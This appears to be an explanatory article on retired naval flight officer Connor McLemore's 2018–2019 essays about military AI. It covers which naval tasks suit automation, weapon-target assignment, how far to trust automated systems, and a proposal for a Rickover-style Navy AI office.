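# Connor McLemore on artificial intelligence in naval warfare and trust in military AI

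## Connor McLemore's career and research

Connor McLemore is a retired US Navy flight officer who now works as an operations research analyst, using mathematics and modelling to support military decisions. In 2018 and 2019, while still in the Navy, he co-wrote three essays on military artificial intelligence for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and national security. In them he and his co-authors ask which tasks the Navy should automate, who within it should be answerable for AI, and how people can stay accountable for weapons that act faster than anyone can follow.

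The essays are worth reading mainly because they give the views of people who might have had to operate military AI systems or recommend buying them. McLemore had worked in an aircraft whose crew manages air battles as they happen, before moving to the Navy office that assesses what the service should buy. He is not an AI researcher, and the essays contain no new technical results.

### Flight officer, teacher, analyst

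McLemore flew in the E-2C Hawkeye, an unarmed, twin-propeller carrier aircraft with a large rotating radar dome above its fuselage. Two pilots fly it while naval flight officers in the cabin behind them watch the radar, warn the fleet of approaching aircraft and direct friendly fighters towards them. Much of that job is doing by hand what the essays propose to automate, which is tracking many moving contacts and pairing the dangerous ones with something that can stop them.

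By June 2018, McLemore had served for 18 years and graduated from the Navy Fighter Weapons School (Topgun), according to the biographical note in McLemore and Lauzen (2018), *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare*. He also had a master's degree in operations research from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and another from the Naval War College in Rhode Island, in national security and strategic studies. He went back to Monterey in 2014 to teach as a military assistant professor, and was also the school's Operations Research Program Officer.

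He then moved to OPNAV N81, the Assessment Division of the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, which analyses what the Navy should buy. He led a team there whose studies informed decisions worth billions of dollars, according to *Connor McLemore* (2024), a speaker's page from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

He retired after 20 years of service and became a principal operations research analyst at CANA Advisors, an analytics company, where he still worked in 2026. CANA is separate from CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses, which also does research for the Navy. Since 2014 he has chaired National Security Applications at ProbabilityManagement.org, a nonprofit that promotes a common format for storing uncertain quantities as data. Most of his recent publications have come from his work there.

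### His writing on AI

War on the Rocks' author page, *connor mclemore*, lists four essays, three of them on AI. With a later book chapter, they seem to make up all his public writing on the subject:

- June 2018: *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare*, with Hans Lauzen, on which tasks suit automation.
- September 2018: War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, with Eric Jimenez, on who should lead the Navy's AI work and answer for it.
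- September 2019: *The Devil You Know*, with Charles Clark, on trust and accountability.
- April 2021: a chapter with Clark for *AI at War*, a collection from the Naval Institute Press.

The fourth essay on the magazine's page, which McLemore wrote with David Alderson in July 2018, is about fuel supply in a Pacific war, not AI.

McLemore's three co-authors on AI were all serving at OPNAV N81, close to where the Navy makes its spending plans, when they wrote with him. Lauzen analysed communications. Jimenez was a nuclear submarine officer, which helps to explain why one of the essays takes Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the nuclear navy, as its model. Clark flew helicopters and had a degree in computer science. Each essay carries a notice that the views are the authors' own, so none is evidence of Navy policy.

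According to an editor's note, the essay by Clark and McLemore (2019), *The Devil You Know*, is based on their then-forthcoming chapter in Tangredi and Galdorisi (2021), *AI at War*. The book brought together more than thirty experts, including a former deputy secretary of defense and several retired admirals. McLemore also spoke about accountability for AI at a Naval War College conference, where several of the book's other contributors presented (U.S. Naval War College, *US Naval War College Conference on Artificial Intelligence*).

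Hoffman (2022), reviewing *AI at War* for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, called it the most important book on the topic since Paul Scharre's *Army of None*. He singled out three of its 19 chapters, but not Clark and McLemore's. In one of the three, Adam Aycock and William Glenney reported that many AI products could help with specific tactical tasks, but that none was likely to give a fleet commander a war-winning advantage soon. McLemore's essays have roughly the same focus. He writes about using AI for jobs within a battle and leaves the running of a war to people.

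He appears to have published no essay on AI since the book. His later work is mostly about military readiness, with some on assigning weapons to targets. A June 2026 talk on modelling unmanned cargo vehicles for supplying scattered forces under attack is the closest he has come to the earlier subject. The essays therefore record what he and his co-authors thought in 2018 and 2019, and he doesn't seem to have revised those views in print.

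### What the essays mean by AI

Operations research took shape largely in the Second World War, when scientists in Britain and the United States began to study military decisions with data. In one well-known result, British analysts found from shipping records that large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships than small ones. The usual method is to describe a decision as a set of choices, limits and a goal, and then compute which choice serves the goal best. Planning delivery routes is a standard civilian example, and deciding which missile to fire at which incoming threat has much the same mathematical structure.

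In machine learning, a program derives rules from examples instead of having a person write them. To build a system that finds warships in photographs, people first sort thousands of images by hand into those that show a warship and those that don't. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the human labels, and it can then classify new pictures. McLemore and Lauzen call the hand-sorting machine learning's "dirty secret", since human labour is often the only efficient way to get clean training data. Once trained, a system usually needs fresh data only when the patterns of interest change.

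The essays use "AI" for both kinds of program, which is looser than many engineers would accept. The difference matters when judging the essays' proposals. A routine that computes the best pairing of missiles and threats may involve no training data. It fails when someone has described the problem badly, whereas an image classifier fails when new images no longer resemble its training examples.

Both are narrow AI, meaning that each performs one defined kind of task rather than having general human abilities. In 2018 McLemore and Lauzen described general AI as science fiction. They were writing before general-purpose language models were widely used, so a reader who pictures a modern chatbot whenever the essays mention AI will misread them.

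### A fast model of naval campaigns

Two years before the first of the essays, McLemore published operations research on the kind of battle they discuss. McLemore, Gaver and Jacobs (2016) describe the Distributed Interaction Campaign Model in *A model for geographically distributed combat interactions*. They built it for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which makes long-range comparisons of American and rival military power.

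The model represents battles between swarms of ships and aircraft spread over a wide area. Analysts usually study such campaigns with detailed simulations, which are expensive and take a long time to run. McLemore and his co-authors designed their model to be fast, for commanders and analysts with little time or money. An analyst can change the make-up of a force, or suppose that the enemy has lost some of its command links or wide-area surveillance, and compare how the fighting turns out. The model can also help a commander allocate forces and choose which parts of the enemy's force to attack first. It allows for uncertainty about the opponent's plan, so the user doesn't have to rely on a single guess.

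A quick model leaves out detail. That can be worthwhile when the biggest unknown is the enemy's intention, because a precise simulation of the wrong plan is not much use, and a fast model lets an analyst try many plans. It's less worthwhile when the outcome depends on the detail the model leaves out. The article demonstrates the method on a simple test scenario, which shows how to use the model but not how well it would predict a real campaign.

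The June 2018 essay expresses the same preference by calling on the Navy to judge AI against benchmarks for a "good enough, fast enough" solution.

### From "ready or not?" to "how ready for what?"

McLemore's longest-running project is about readiness, which the Military Operations Research Society (MORS) describes as the degree to which US forces can do what the nation asks of them. He has worked on it mainly with Shaun Doheney, a former Marine officer; Sam Savage, who directs ProbabilityManagement.org; and Philip Fahringer of the defence company Lockheed Martin.

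American units report readiness against lists of essential tasks. Each task has a performance standard, and a unit that meets it reports itself ready. Doheney, Sam Gray, McLemore and Savage explain the problems with this in *Measuring Military Readiness* (INFORMS, 2019). A cut-off discards information. If the standard is 70% of riders and horses, a unit just short of it sends the same report as a unit with none. If units report percentages instead, nobody can combine them without more information.

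For example, if two squadrons each have an 80% chance of being ready on a given day, the chance that a commander will have what a mission needs depends on how the squadrons' problems are related and on whether the mission needs both squadrons or only one.

| How the squadrons' readiness is related | Both ready | At least one ready |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 96% |
| Rise and fall together | 80% | 80% |
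| Never unready on the same day | 60% | 100% |

If the squadrons are independent, the chance that both are ready is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If they share a stock of spare parts and a shortage grounds both at once, they are always ready together, and the chance is 80%. Compared with independence, this raises the chance of being ready for a mission that needs both squadrons but lowers it for a mission that needs either one. Each squadron reports 80% in both cases, so the commander can't tell from the reports alone which row of the table applies.

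McLemore and his colleagues propose storing a column of possible outcomes for each unit instead of a single score. Each row represents one occasion, such as a past month or one run of a simulation, and that occasion is the same for every unit. To measure two units' combined readiness, an analyst adds their columns row by row and counts the rows where the total meets the mission's need. If a parts shortage hit both squadrons in March, the March row already reflects it, so nobody has to estimate a correlation separately.

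The article illustrates this with an imaginary kingdom that has two units of ten messengers each, where a unit needs seven available riders to count as ready. The first unit averages five and is ready 21% of the time; the second averages six and is ready 38% of the time. The king adds the two percentages and gets 59%, which is not a meaningful figure. Adding the riders row by row gives a 92% chance of having enough, because the combined pool averages eleven riders and the job still takes seven. This assumes that riders from different units can work together and that the kingdom needs only one unit's worth of them, so the result depends a good deal on what the riders must be ready for.

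Any spreadsheet can do the arithmetic. Getting reliable data is harder, since units have to record the same occasions in the same way, and past months may be a poor guide to performance in a war. The INFORMS article allows for more than one reading of the underlying data but opposes letting commanders overrule a bad forecast by declaring it good. A commander who goes ahead despite poor odds should acknowledge the risk and take responsibility for it. McLemore and Clark were asking for much the same from the operators of automated weapons that autumn.

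An early article on the project by Doheney, McLemore and Savage won a 2020 prize for the best technical article in *Phalanx*, a magazine of military analysis, according to ProbabilityManagement.org's *Military Readiness*. *Military Readiness* also lists a fuller account in the *Military Operations Research* journal and an essay for the Center for International Maritime Security, both written with Fahringer and published in 2021. Two service chiefs called for a rigorous, analytical readiness framework in 2021, as Jackson and Berger (2023) recall in *Readiness Redefined*. Outside the group, RAND's *Rethinking Readiness* also recommends giving ranges, where feasible, instead of rating forces as ready or not ready.

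The Department of Defense seems not to have adopted the framework. McLemore was still recommending it to the department in 2024, and in June 2026 Fahringer was due to give a talk titled "Readiness is relative and qualitative, but it shouldn't be".

McLemore and Savage have since applied the idea to weapons. In *CEU Course*, a 2026 announcement, Savage explains that analysts who assign weapons to targets typically try to maximise the average damage to the enemy, and he proposes maximising the chance of winning instead. The two goals can favour different plans. Suppose a commander must sink at least three of four enemy ships to win. One plan always sinks exactly two. Another sinks all four 40% of the time and none otherwise. The first plan has the better average, 2 ships against 1.6, but it never wins. Pairing weapons with threats is also among the first jobs that McLemore and Lauzen wanted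 the Navy to automate, and a program set to maximise average damage would choose the first plan.

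## Which naval tasks to automate: the June 2018 essay with Hans Lauzen

In June 2018 the Navy was requesting $62.5 million for AI and rapid prototyping in the next budget year. McLemore and Lauzen thought Navy leaders had said often enough that they needed AI, and should now work out which tasks to use it for.

McLemore and Lauzen argue that a task suits automation if its rules or patterns are predictable and hard for an opponent to disrupt. They would leave people the tasks whose rules change unpredictably. They consider AI useful if its results are good enough and arrive a little faster or cost a little less than a person's.

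Their main example is poker. In 2017 a program consistently beat professionals at the two-player game for the first time, although neither side can see the other's cards. It generated an enormous number of hands and learned which patterns of play won. If the players could instead make up a new game before every hand, that experience would be of little use, while a person could still think through what the new rules implied.

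McLemore and Lauzen class two naval planning jobs as predictable: scheduling the supply ships that refuel the fleet under way, and routing the aircraft that carry people and cargo each day around an amphibious ready group, a small group of ships carrying Marines. Recognising a warship in an image is riskier, because its crew can change how it looks.

The test doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. A bad refuelling schedule wastes fuel, while a missile fired at the wrong aircraft kills people. Johnson, Green and colleagues took this into account in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), noting that riskier decisions often require a person. They divided the use of a weapon into 28 steps, from detecting something to judging the result of the shot, and scored eight AI methods against them, relying on their own judgement rather than results from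 working systems. One step is checking the rules of engagement, the orders on when a crew may fire. Commanders write those rules in advance and an enemy can't rewrite them, so the 2018 test would seem to favour automating the check, though many officers would probably still want a person to do it.

### What a system at sea needs

McLemore and Lauzen list four requirements for a naval AI system: data sources, communication paths and databases, algorithms, and interfaces. Meeting all four doesn't guarantee a useful system, but neglecting any of them makes a useless one much more likely.

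Much of the Navy's data sits in old databases that are hard to access. Merging them might be the long-term answer, but McLemore and Lauzen expected quicker gains from making the existing ones more accessible. The Navy has since done some of this. A tool called SAILOR now gives AI-written answers from more than 200,000 documents in over 100 Navy systems, according to the *2025 Year in Review* from NAVWAR, the command that runs the service's information systems. But in August 2026 a Marine planner checking a deployed unit's supplies still had to query several databases and build a spreadsheet, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). The Marines were testing an AI tool to do this work.

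Data also costs more at sea. A warship gathers it with expensive sensors and sends it over radios and data links that carry far less than an internet connection ashore. McLemore and Lauzen therefore want the Navy to decide exactly which data an application needs, and what that data will cost, before buying anything, because extra features can unexpectedly require more data. As a warning, they cite the Air Force's Air Operations Center 10.2 contract, which was meant to turn raw data into information for directing battles. The Air Force cancelled it in 2017 after the cost rose from $374 million to $745 million. They don't show that data caused the overrun, so the example is better evidence that big military software projects go wrong than that data makes them expensive.

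An enemy will also try to cut the links. Admiral Caudle said at a February 2026 conference covered by Janes that "communications will be disrupted" in a war. In CIMSEC's *Future Tech* section that July, John Babick put the loss of the satellite link first among the questions a destroyer's second-in-command should ask about AI on board. One remedy is to put the computing on the ship. Lockheed Martin is working with the Navy to do that for some of the data processing behind Aegis, the combat system it makes that is used on American destroyers, according to the company's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More*.

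McLemore and Lauzen also insist that the Navy, not its contractors, should own the data and any analysis of it, so that it can change suppliers. They point to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for automatically recognising objects in drone footage. Google had just announced that it wouldn't renew its contract, but McLemore and Lauzen expected other companies to step in because the Defense Department owned the data. Palantir did take over the project, and its Maven Smart System now has a prominent place in NATO's intelligence and surveillance work, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025).

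Owning the data gives a customer less protection when the product is a general-purpose language model, because the supplier trains it mostly on other data. A customer who falls out with the supplier can't rebuild the model and has to find another company with a comparable one. The Trump administration locked Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on restrictions covering fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, The Decoder reported, and OpenAI soon agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. McLemore and Lauzen had worried about ethical choices that contractors make implicitly, in their designs and training data. They wanted the Navy's experts to set the rules, since the Navy would take the blame for failures. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its choices openly, and the dispute was over whether a supplier could impose them.

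McLemore and Lauzen expected algorithms to be cheap compared with sensors and communications. They argued that good methods are often free, so the Navy should adapt them and rarely build its own. They discussed interfaces only briefly, warning that a sleek one can hide terrible AI.

### Pairing weapons with threats

McLemore and Lauzen named three combat tasks that the Navy should start to automate: allocating radio frequencies as conditions change, pairing a ship's weapons with a swarm of incoming threats, and coordinating the Navy's own swarms against scattered moving targets. They thought a program could produce plans as good as the staff's, orders of magnitude faster. They argued that the Navy's manual decision-making was so slow that a capable enemy could overwhelm it.

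The second task is a version of the weapon-target assignment problem. Each threat has a value, meaning the damage it will do if it gets through, and each weapon has some probability of hitting each threat. If every shot succeeds or fails independently, the probability that a threat survives is the product of the probabilities that each weapon fired at it misses. The program looks for the plan that minimises

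expected loss = Σᵢ vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

where vᵢ is the value of threat i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j hits it, and the product covers only the weapons fired at that threat. If nobody fires at a threat, its full value counts as a loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that threat 1 is worth 10 and threat 2 is worth 4. Interceptor A has a 0.8 probability of hitting threat 1 and a 0.7 probability of hitting threat 2. For interceptor B, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. Sending A at threat 1 and B at threat 2 leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8, or 5.2. Swapping them leaves 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3, or 4.2.

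| Plan | Expected loss if threat 2 is real | Expected loss if threat 2 is a worthless decoy |
|---|---|---|
| A at threat 1, B at threat 2 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| B at threat 1, A at threat 2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Both at threat 1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Both at threat 2 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

Interceptor A is more useful against threat 2, although the natural choice is to send the better interceptor at the more dangerous threat. B is nearly as good as A against threat 1 but almost useless against threat 2.

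A computer is the right tool for assigning weapons to threats. There are four possible plans for two weapons and two threats, but 10²⁰ for twenty weapons and ten threats. A practical program therefore uses shortcuts to find a good plan in time, though it may not be the best one.

If threat 2 is a decoy (the last column of the table), the plan that looked best leaves an expected loss of 3.0, while firing both interceptors at threat 1 would leave 0.6. With these numbers, both shots should go to threat 1 unless the crew is at least 86% sure that threat 2 is real. A program can take this uncertainty into account only if a person or another system supplies a sound estimate of how likely threat 2 is to be real.

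So weapon pairing only partly passes the 2018 test. The arithmetic is fixed, but the enemy chooses what to launch and has a strong incentive to make the inputs misleading. McLemore and Lauzen don't distinguish between the arithmetic and the inputs when they recommend automating the task, although they warn about deception when they discuss images.

### Does deception still work?

McLemore and Lauzen warn that automated pattern recognition can fail after small changes in a pattern, so an opponent who can make such changes can fool it. An image classifier learns whatever features separated the pictures in its training set, and those may not be the features that make a ship a warship. They would use pattern recognition only where an adversary can't easily manipulate the patterns it relies on.

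The public record since then suggests that the underlying problem remains, though it doesn't measure how often deception succeeds. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for AI that could identify threats amid the confusion of missile defence. New weapons have also caused problems. Eckstein (2024) reported in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had to update Aegis to deal with unfamiliar Houthi missile and drone attacks in the Red Sea, even though destroyers using the system were shooting the weapons down.

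The speed of revision has changed. Lockheed Martin calls the old process "plodding" and hopes that onboard computing will let Aegis, its own product, learn from new threats in close to real time. If it does, a pattern that changes every few months would no longer be a good reason to keep a task manual. Faster learning still wouldn't help much against a trick that an enemy has saved for the first hour of a war.

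### What the Navy has automated

Programs for both planning jobs already existed when the essay came out. In *Scheduling combat logistic force replenishments at sea for the US Navy*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2019) reported that Navy schedulers had been using the Replenishment at Sea Planner for six years. It plans supply ships' voyages several weeks ahead, in four-hour steps, to keep costs down in peacetime or maximize deliveries in a conflict. Brown, DeGrange and colleagues (2017), in a paper with almost the same title, reported that it was saving millions of dollars a year by reducing fuel use. It may not have fully replaced manual scheduling, since Reel (2024), in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Analysis of Persistence and Rolling Horizon Window Selection*, still describes it as a "promising alternative" to that slow process.

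McLemore had worked on the aircraft-routing problem himself as co-advisor of the thesis *Rapid Airlift Planning for Amphibious-Ready Groups* (Hartman, 2015). Hartman, a naval officer, knew from experience that planning by hand could take 12 hours and would consider only a few routes. His program ran for an hour or less on each of 18 realistic test cases, which had up to four aircraft and 500 transport requests. In three cases, it reached the time limit before it could guarantee a plan within 10% of the best possible.

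Yakici, Dell and colleagues (2018), including Hartman and McLemore, then tried a faster method in *Daily aircraft routing for amphibious ready groups*. They used ant colony optimisation, a search technique loosely modelled on how ants find short paths to food. Within a few minutes, it produced plans that matched or came close to the best known ones, and they sent the finished tool to Navy planners.

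The project is a fair test of the advice to adapt existing algorithms. The team started from a published method but had to tailor it to ships that accept aircraft only at certain hours and to flights on which two aircraft must travel together. McLemore and Lauzen were more optimistic about weapons, and thought that "minor modifications" to the kind of algorithm UPS uses to route its trucks could produce real-time weapon assignments. That was probably too hopeful, because targets, unlike delivery addresses, can move and be disguised.

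Both planning tools use optimisation, an established part of operations research long before 2018, and neither learns from examples. The essay's clearest naval successes therefore support its advice on choosing tasks, but they are weak evidence about machine learning.

Progress on the combat tasks looks slower, at least in public. C4ISRNet (2023) reported that the Navy was planning decision aids to help crews on several ships find the engagement with the best chance of success. This is weapon-target assignment across a group of ships, with people making the choice. According to NAVSEA, the command that oversees ships and their combat systems, a Navy team had 26 service members try a decision aid for firing lasers and reported an "overwhelming need" for it. That is stronger evidence of demand than of performance. Defense One (2025) reported plans to test Iris, software that processes data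 on possible targets, aboard two ships in 2026.

The Navy has mostly shown planning tools for swarms. In June 2025 it demonstrated software that runs thousands of simulations to choose a mix and arrangement of drones and sensors for a mission (Naval Aviation News, *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech*, 2025). In September 2026 it tested a way of sharing mission plans with autonomous aircraft (Ceder, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, 2026). A month later, Vincent reported on the first uncrewed vessel to deploy in support of an aircraft carrier's strike group (*US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026). McLemore and Lauzen had in mind a swarm that finds and attacks moving ships, and none of these amounts to one.

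Some of the Navy's other plans for AI fit their test well. In January 2025 a Navy officer named maintenance as one of three areas where the service wanted AI to make a difference, according to FedTech's *WEST 2025* (2025). Wear on a pump, for example, follows fairly regular patterns and involves no deception. Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner told an industry event that AI in the Navy's maritime operations centres, the headquarters that run fleets, already helps generate courses of action by modelling possible responses to the enemy, ExecutiveBiz reported. That use fits the test less well because it is close to the open-ended thinking that McLemore and Lauzen reserved for people.

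### "Thinking" AI since 2018

Their description of AI has dated badly. They called general AI science fiction and wrote that AI could be trained but couldn't learn to think. They noted that IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, couldn't do the unstructured learning that a college degree requires.

A year before the essay, in June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Developers train these models on a very broad range of material instead of on one task, as Mishra and colleagues explain, and users then adapt them to many purposes, including military ones. Current models write software, answer university-level questions across most subjects and carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. People can still argue about whether that is thinking, but AI is no longer confined to tasks for which someone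 has specifically trained it. A Navy commander said on a panel covered by AFCEA that, by January 2025, one Navy programme office had deployed about 20 systems resembling ChatGPT to answer sailors' questions from technical manuals.

The poker example shows how the 2018 test needs revising. A current model can usually play a reasonable hand of a made-up game if someone explains the rules, so a change of rules is much less of an obstacle when the machine receives the new ones. In a battle the enemy hides the new rules, and the model has to notice from poor and possibly faked evidence that anything has changed. The test still looks sound for that case. Human crews face the same problem, so the useful comparison is how often the same trick would fool a person and a machine. McLemore and Lauzen offer no evidence on that.

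### Too much trust or too little

McLemore and Lauzen think too much trust in AI is likely to do the Navy more harm than too little, because AI connected to weapons could do enormous damage quickly. They argue that leaders shouldn't assume sailors who raise doubts "don't get it". People use Uber or Google without knowing how the algorithms work. Sailors don't need to be experts either, but they need a firmer grasp than those users of what a system can and can't do.

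Their remedy is to set understandable "good enough, fast enough" benchmarks when buying a system and to let confidence grow as the system meets them. For weapon pairing, a benchmark might require a plan within two seconds whose expected loss is at most 10% above the best possible. Such a test would be easy to understand and worth having, but it would not reveal the decoy problem unless the testers included decoys.

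The essay offers little support for the claim that too much trust is the greater danger. Accidental shootdowns by Patriot air defence batteries in 2003 are better evidence for it. The essay's case for automation also counts against it, since a crew that refuses to use a fast system against a swarm may lose the ship. Which mistake is worse surely depends on the situation. Too much trust looks more dangerous in peacetime, with airliners overhead, while too little may be more dangerous under mass attack.

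By 2026 the Pentagon's leaders were more worried about delay. The Decoder reported that their new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. The Navy's July 2026 strategy describes data and AI as no less integral to combat than people and munitions, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A navy can buy AI quickly and still train its sailors to doubt it, so this doesn't directly contradict McLemore and Lauzen, but speed does leave less time to build confidence slowly, as they recommended.

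In the CIMSEC article, Babick wants sailors to trust AI enough to use it but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves. Sometimes fairly mundane changes can earn that trust. When the replenishment planner recalculates a schedule, the new optimal schedule may move deliveries that ships were counting on. Reel added a penalty for such changes, accepting a little less efficiency so that schedulers could rely on the plan.

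## Who should be answerable for AI in the Navy: the September 2018 essay with Eric Jimenez

Three months after his essay with Lauzen, McLemore published another with Eric Jimenez in War on the Rocks. They complained that no officer answered to the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the service, for getting AI into the fleet. They wanted the Navy to appoint one and to copy the way Hyman Rickover had built its nuclear fleet.

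The Navy issued a formal requirement for a nuclear submarine in 1947, when it had no sailors trained on reactors and no industry or shipyards to build them. USS Nautilus got under way on nuclear power less than eight years later. McLemore and Jimenez credit this to Rickover and his office, now called Naval Reactors. They add that American nuclear vessels had since run for more than 6,200 reactor-years without a radiological incident.

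McLemore and Jimenez considered military AI proven in concept and blamed the delay on the Navy's organisation. They said AI projects were losing out to established programmes for funding, and the work that went ahead was small, scientific and unhurried. Aviators, submariners and surface officers belong to separate communities, and nobody had authority over AI in all of them. People with technical skills could also earn more in industry. The essay has no budget figures to support the claim about funding, though both men worked in the office that assesses what the Navy should buy.

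Hilger (2018), a Navy engineering officer who had written AI requirements for submarines, described similar trouble two months later. He thought the largest barrier was culture and knowledge, because many leaders didn't understand even the basics of AI or what developing it required. He also wrote that a new AI master's graduate from a leading university could expect a starting salary in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much of the 2018 diagnosis has held up, since Scharre (2026) still names bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture as the real obstacles.

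### The proposed programme

McLemore and Jimenez wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to pick a leader with a technical background in AI and experience of military operations. The leader would control the new organisation's structure, its training and whom it admitted. They thought the right candidate might be fairly junior. Rickover was a captain when he took charge in 1947 and became a rear admiral only in 1953.

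The leader would also need authority from outside the Navy. Rickover held a second post at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of American nuclear technology, and used his powers there to assign people to his programme. McLemore and Jimenez hoped for something similar from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up that June to speed the military use of AI. They suggested a signed agreement between the Navy and the center, with Navy offices inside the center.

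The new organisation's main job would be to develop, build and sustain a high-priority weapons project that used AI. McLemore and Jimenez don't say which weapon, though any of the three combat tasks in the June essay might have served. This is a serious gap, because Rickover's programme had a definite product to deliver, and people could see whether it had done so.

To keep skilled people, McLemore and Jimenez recommended giving them interesting problems and bonuses like the "nuke pay" that nuclear-trained sailors receive, and promoting them faster than operators with less relevant skills. They also wanted accountable military personnel, not contractors, to oversee AI weapons.

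### Training crews to doubt the system

Nuclear-trained sailors first learn general theory at Nuclear Power School and then train on a particular plant. McLemore and Jimenez proposed the same order for training AI operators and emphasized rejecting "blind trust of algorithms". Operators would need to know enough to choose another procedure in an emergency.

McLemore and Jimenez give the example of deciding to switch a system off. In a confused situation, this may be the best way to avoid killing civilians or friendly forces. But they warn that during a fight it may not be the safest choice overall, because the ship also loses the system's protection.

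Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving an automated defence on carries a 2% chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people aboard, an expected loss of 3 lives. If the ship is really under attack, switching the system off raises the chance of a missile hit from 5% to 25%. A hit would kill 50 sailors, so switching off adds an expected loss of 10 lives. Switching off is then safer only if the crew puts the chance of a real attack below 30%. If the chance of shooting down the airliner is 6% instead of 2%, that threshold rises to 90%.

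The crew needs estimates of both the danger outside and how often the system makes mistakes in conditions like these. General theory won't provide the error rate, so someone has to test the particular system, give its operators the results, and repeat this whenever the software changes much.

Submariners face this kind of dilemma with nuclear reactors. Shutting down a reactor is normally the safe response to a fault, but a submarine may need the reactor's power to reach the surface. USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a reactor shutdown left it without propulsion. The Navy later changed its procedures to allow a faster restart. The essay doesn't mention Thresher, though Jimenez, as a nuclear submarine officer, would surely have known about it.

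In the CIMSEC article on destroyers, Babick raises the opposite risk, asking whether losing the AI in a major battle would expose a weakness the crew had never trained for. Crews can safely switch a system off only if they still practise fighting without it.

### Others who wanted a Rickover

Several people with experience in military technology reached similar conclusions. Hilger thought naval nuclear propulsion was a better parallel for AI than nuclear weapons, because propulsion changed how the Navy operated without changing the nature of war. He stressed that Rickover had needed an admiral above him to stop others from ending the project.

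Harrison Schramm and Jeff Kline, both retired naval officers and operations researchers, also called for a single strong personality in their War on the Rocks article *Can Warfighters Remain the Masters of AI?* They cited Rickover and Wayne Meyer, who led the development of the Aegis combat system. Meyer is arguably the closer model, because Aegis depends heavily on software and has to work against an enemy.

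Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who had launched Project Maven, made the most far-reaching proposals. At the October 2019 conference where McLemore spoke about accountability, Work said that the military probably needed a centralised effort such as a "bureau of autonomy", according to the U.S. Naval War College. A year later he recommended a "Naval Reactors-type model" for the whole Pentagon, Breaking Defense (2020) reported. Under this model, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would set technical standards for most military AI and decide which programmes qualified for a share of an extra $7 billion. It could sometimes make the services pay for AI they didn't want, much as an earlier defense secretary had forced them to install GPS. Work admitted that all of the services would fight the plan.

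### How far the analogy holds

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought Work's comparison was only partly apt. In a tweet quoted in FedScoop's *JAIC needs enhanced authorities to coordinate DOD AI efforts, Bob Work says*, he wrote that Rickover had a "singular focus on one issue", while AI was more like electricity or networks.

McLemore and Jimenez had anticipated part of this. They also compared AI to electricity, and pointed out that nuclear power had found uses in spacecraft and other machines as well as submarines. But Rickover built reactors for ships and wasn't responsible for all of those uses. A naval AI office could likewise take on one weapon, which would greatly weaken Shanahan's objection. McLemore and Jimenez, however, want one leader to be accountable for AI across the Navy. That person would find it hard to know maintenance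 software, drones and missile defence each as well as Rickover knew reactors.

The Navy probably also couldn't have given its appointee Rickover's independence. Congress promoted him over more traditional admirals, as Breaking Defense recounts, and his powers extended into another part of the government. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had much less authority to lend an appointee. Its founding memo placed it under the Pentagon's chief information officer and made it responsible for coordinating AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Its early initiatives included maintenance, disaster relief and health. Work's proposal two years later was largely an attempt to give the center the powers that the Rickover model required.

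The U.S. government directed the development of naval reactors and was their main customer, so Rickover could insist on his own standards. McLemore and Jimenez expected private companies to lead in AI for the foreseeable future. They saw this as a reason to build partnerships, but it also weakens their comparison, because a naval AI chief has to buy from companies with many other customers and can't dictate how they build their models.

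Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, raises a problem that better leadership might not solve. He argues that commercial AI works well because stable institutions provide plenty of consistent data and help people agree on what a program should do. War tends to undermine both, because opponents deceive each other, no two campaigns are alike, and even people on the same side disagree about their aims.

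Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour machine learning and finds all of them complicated in war, though commanders do tolerate some error. One condition is that whatever the program learns shouldn't change quickly, which will be harder to meet if AI speeds up war, as many people expect. He therefore expects automation to do best where organisations have already standardised the work, as in logistics and administration.

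A naval AI office could impose common data formats, settle what each system is for and keep engineers available to repair it, but it couldn't stop an enemy from changing tactics. Rickover's engineers had a hard problem, but the physics of a reactor stayed the same while they worked on it. Their successors have also run reactors every day in peacetime, whereas a program for defeating a missile swarm may get its first realistic test in a war.

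The Navy has gained some of the missing experience in recent fighting. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao wrote that American naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Data from that fighting should help against similar weapons, though probably less against China's. Lindsay's argument implies that a logistics system would have been a better first project than a weapon, and the Navy's success with replenishment planning supports this.

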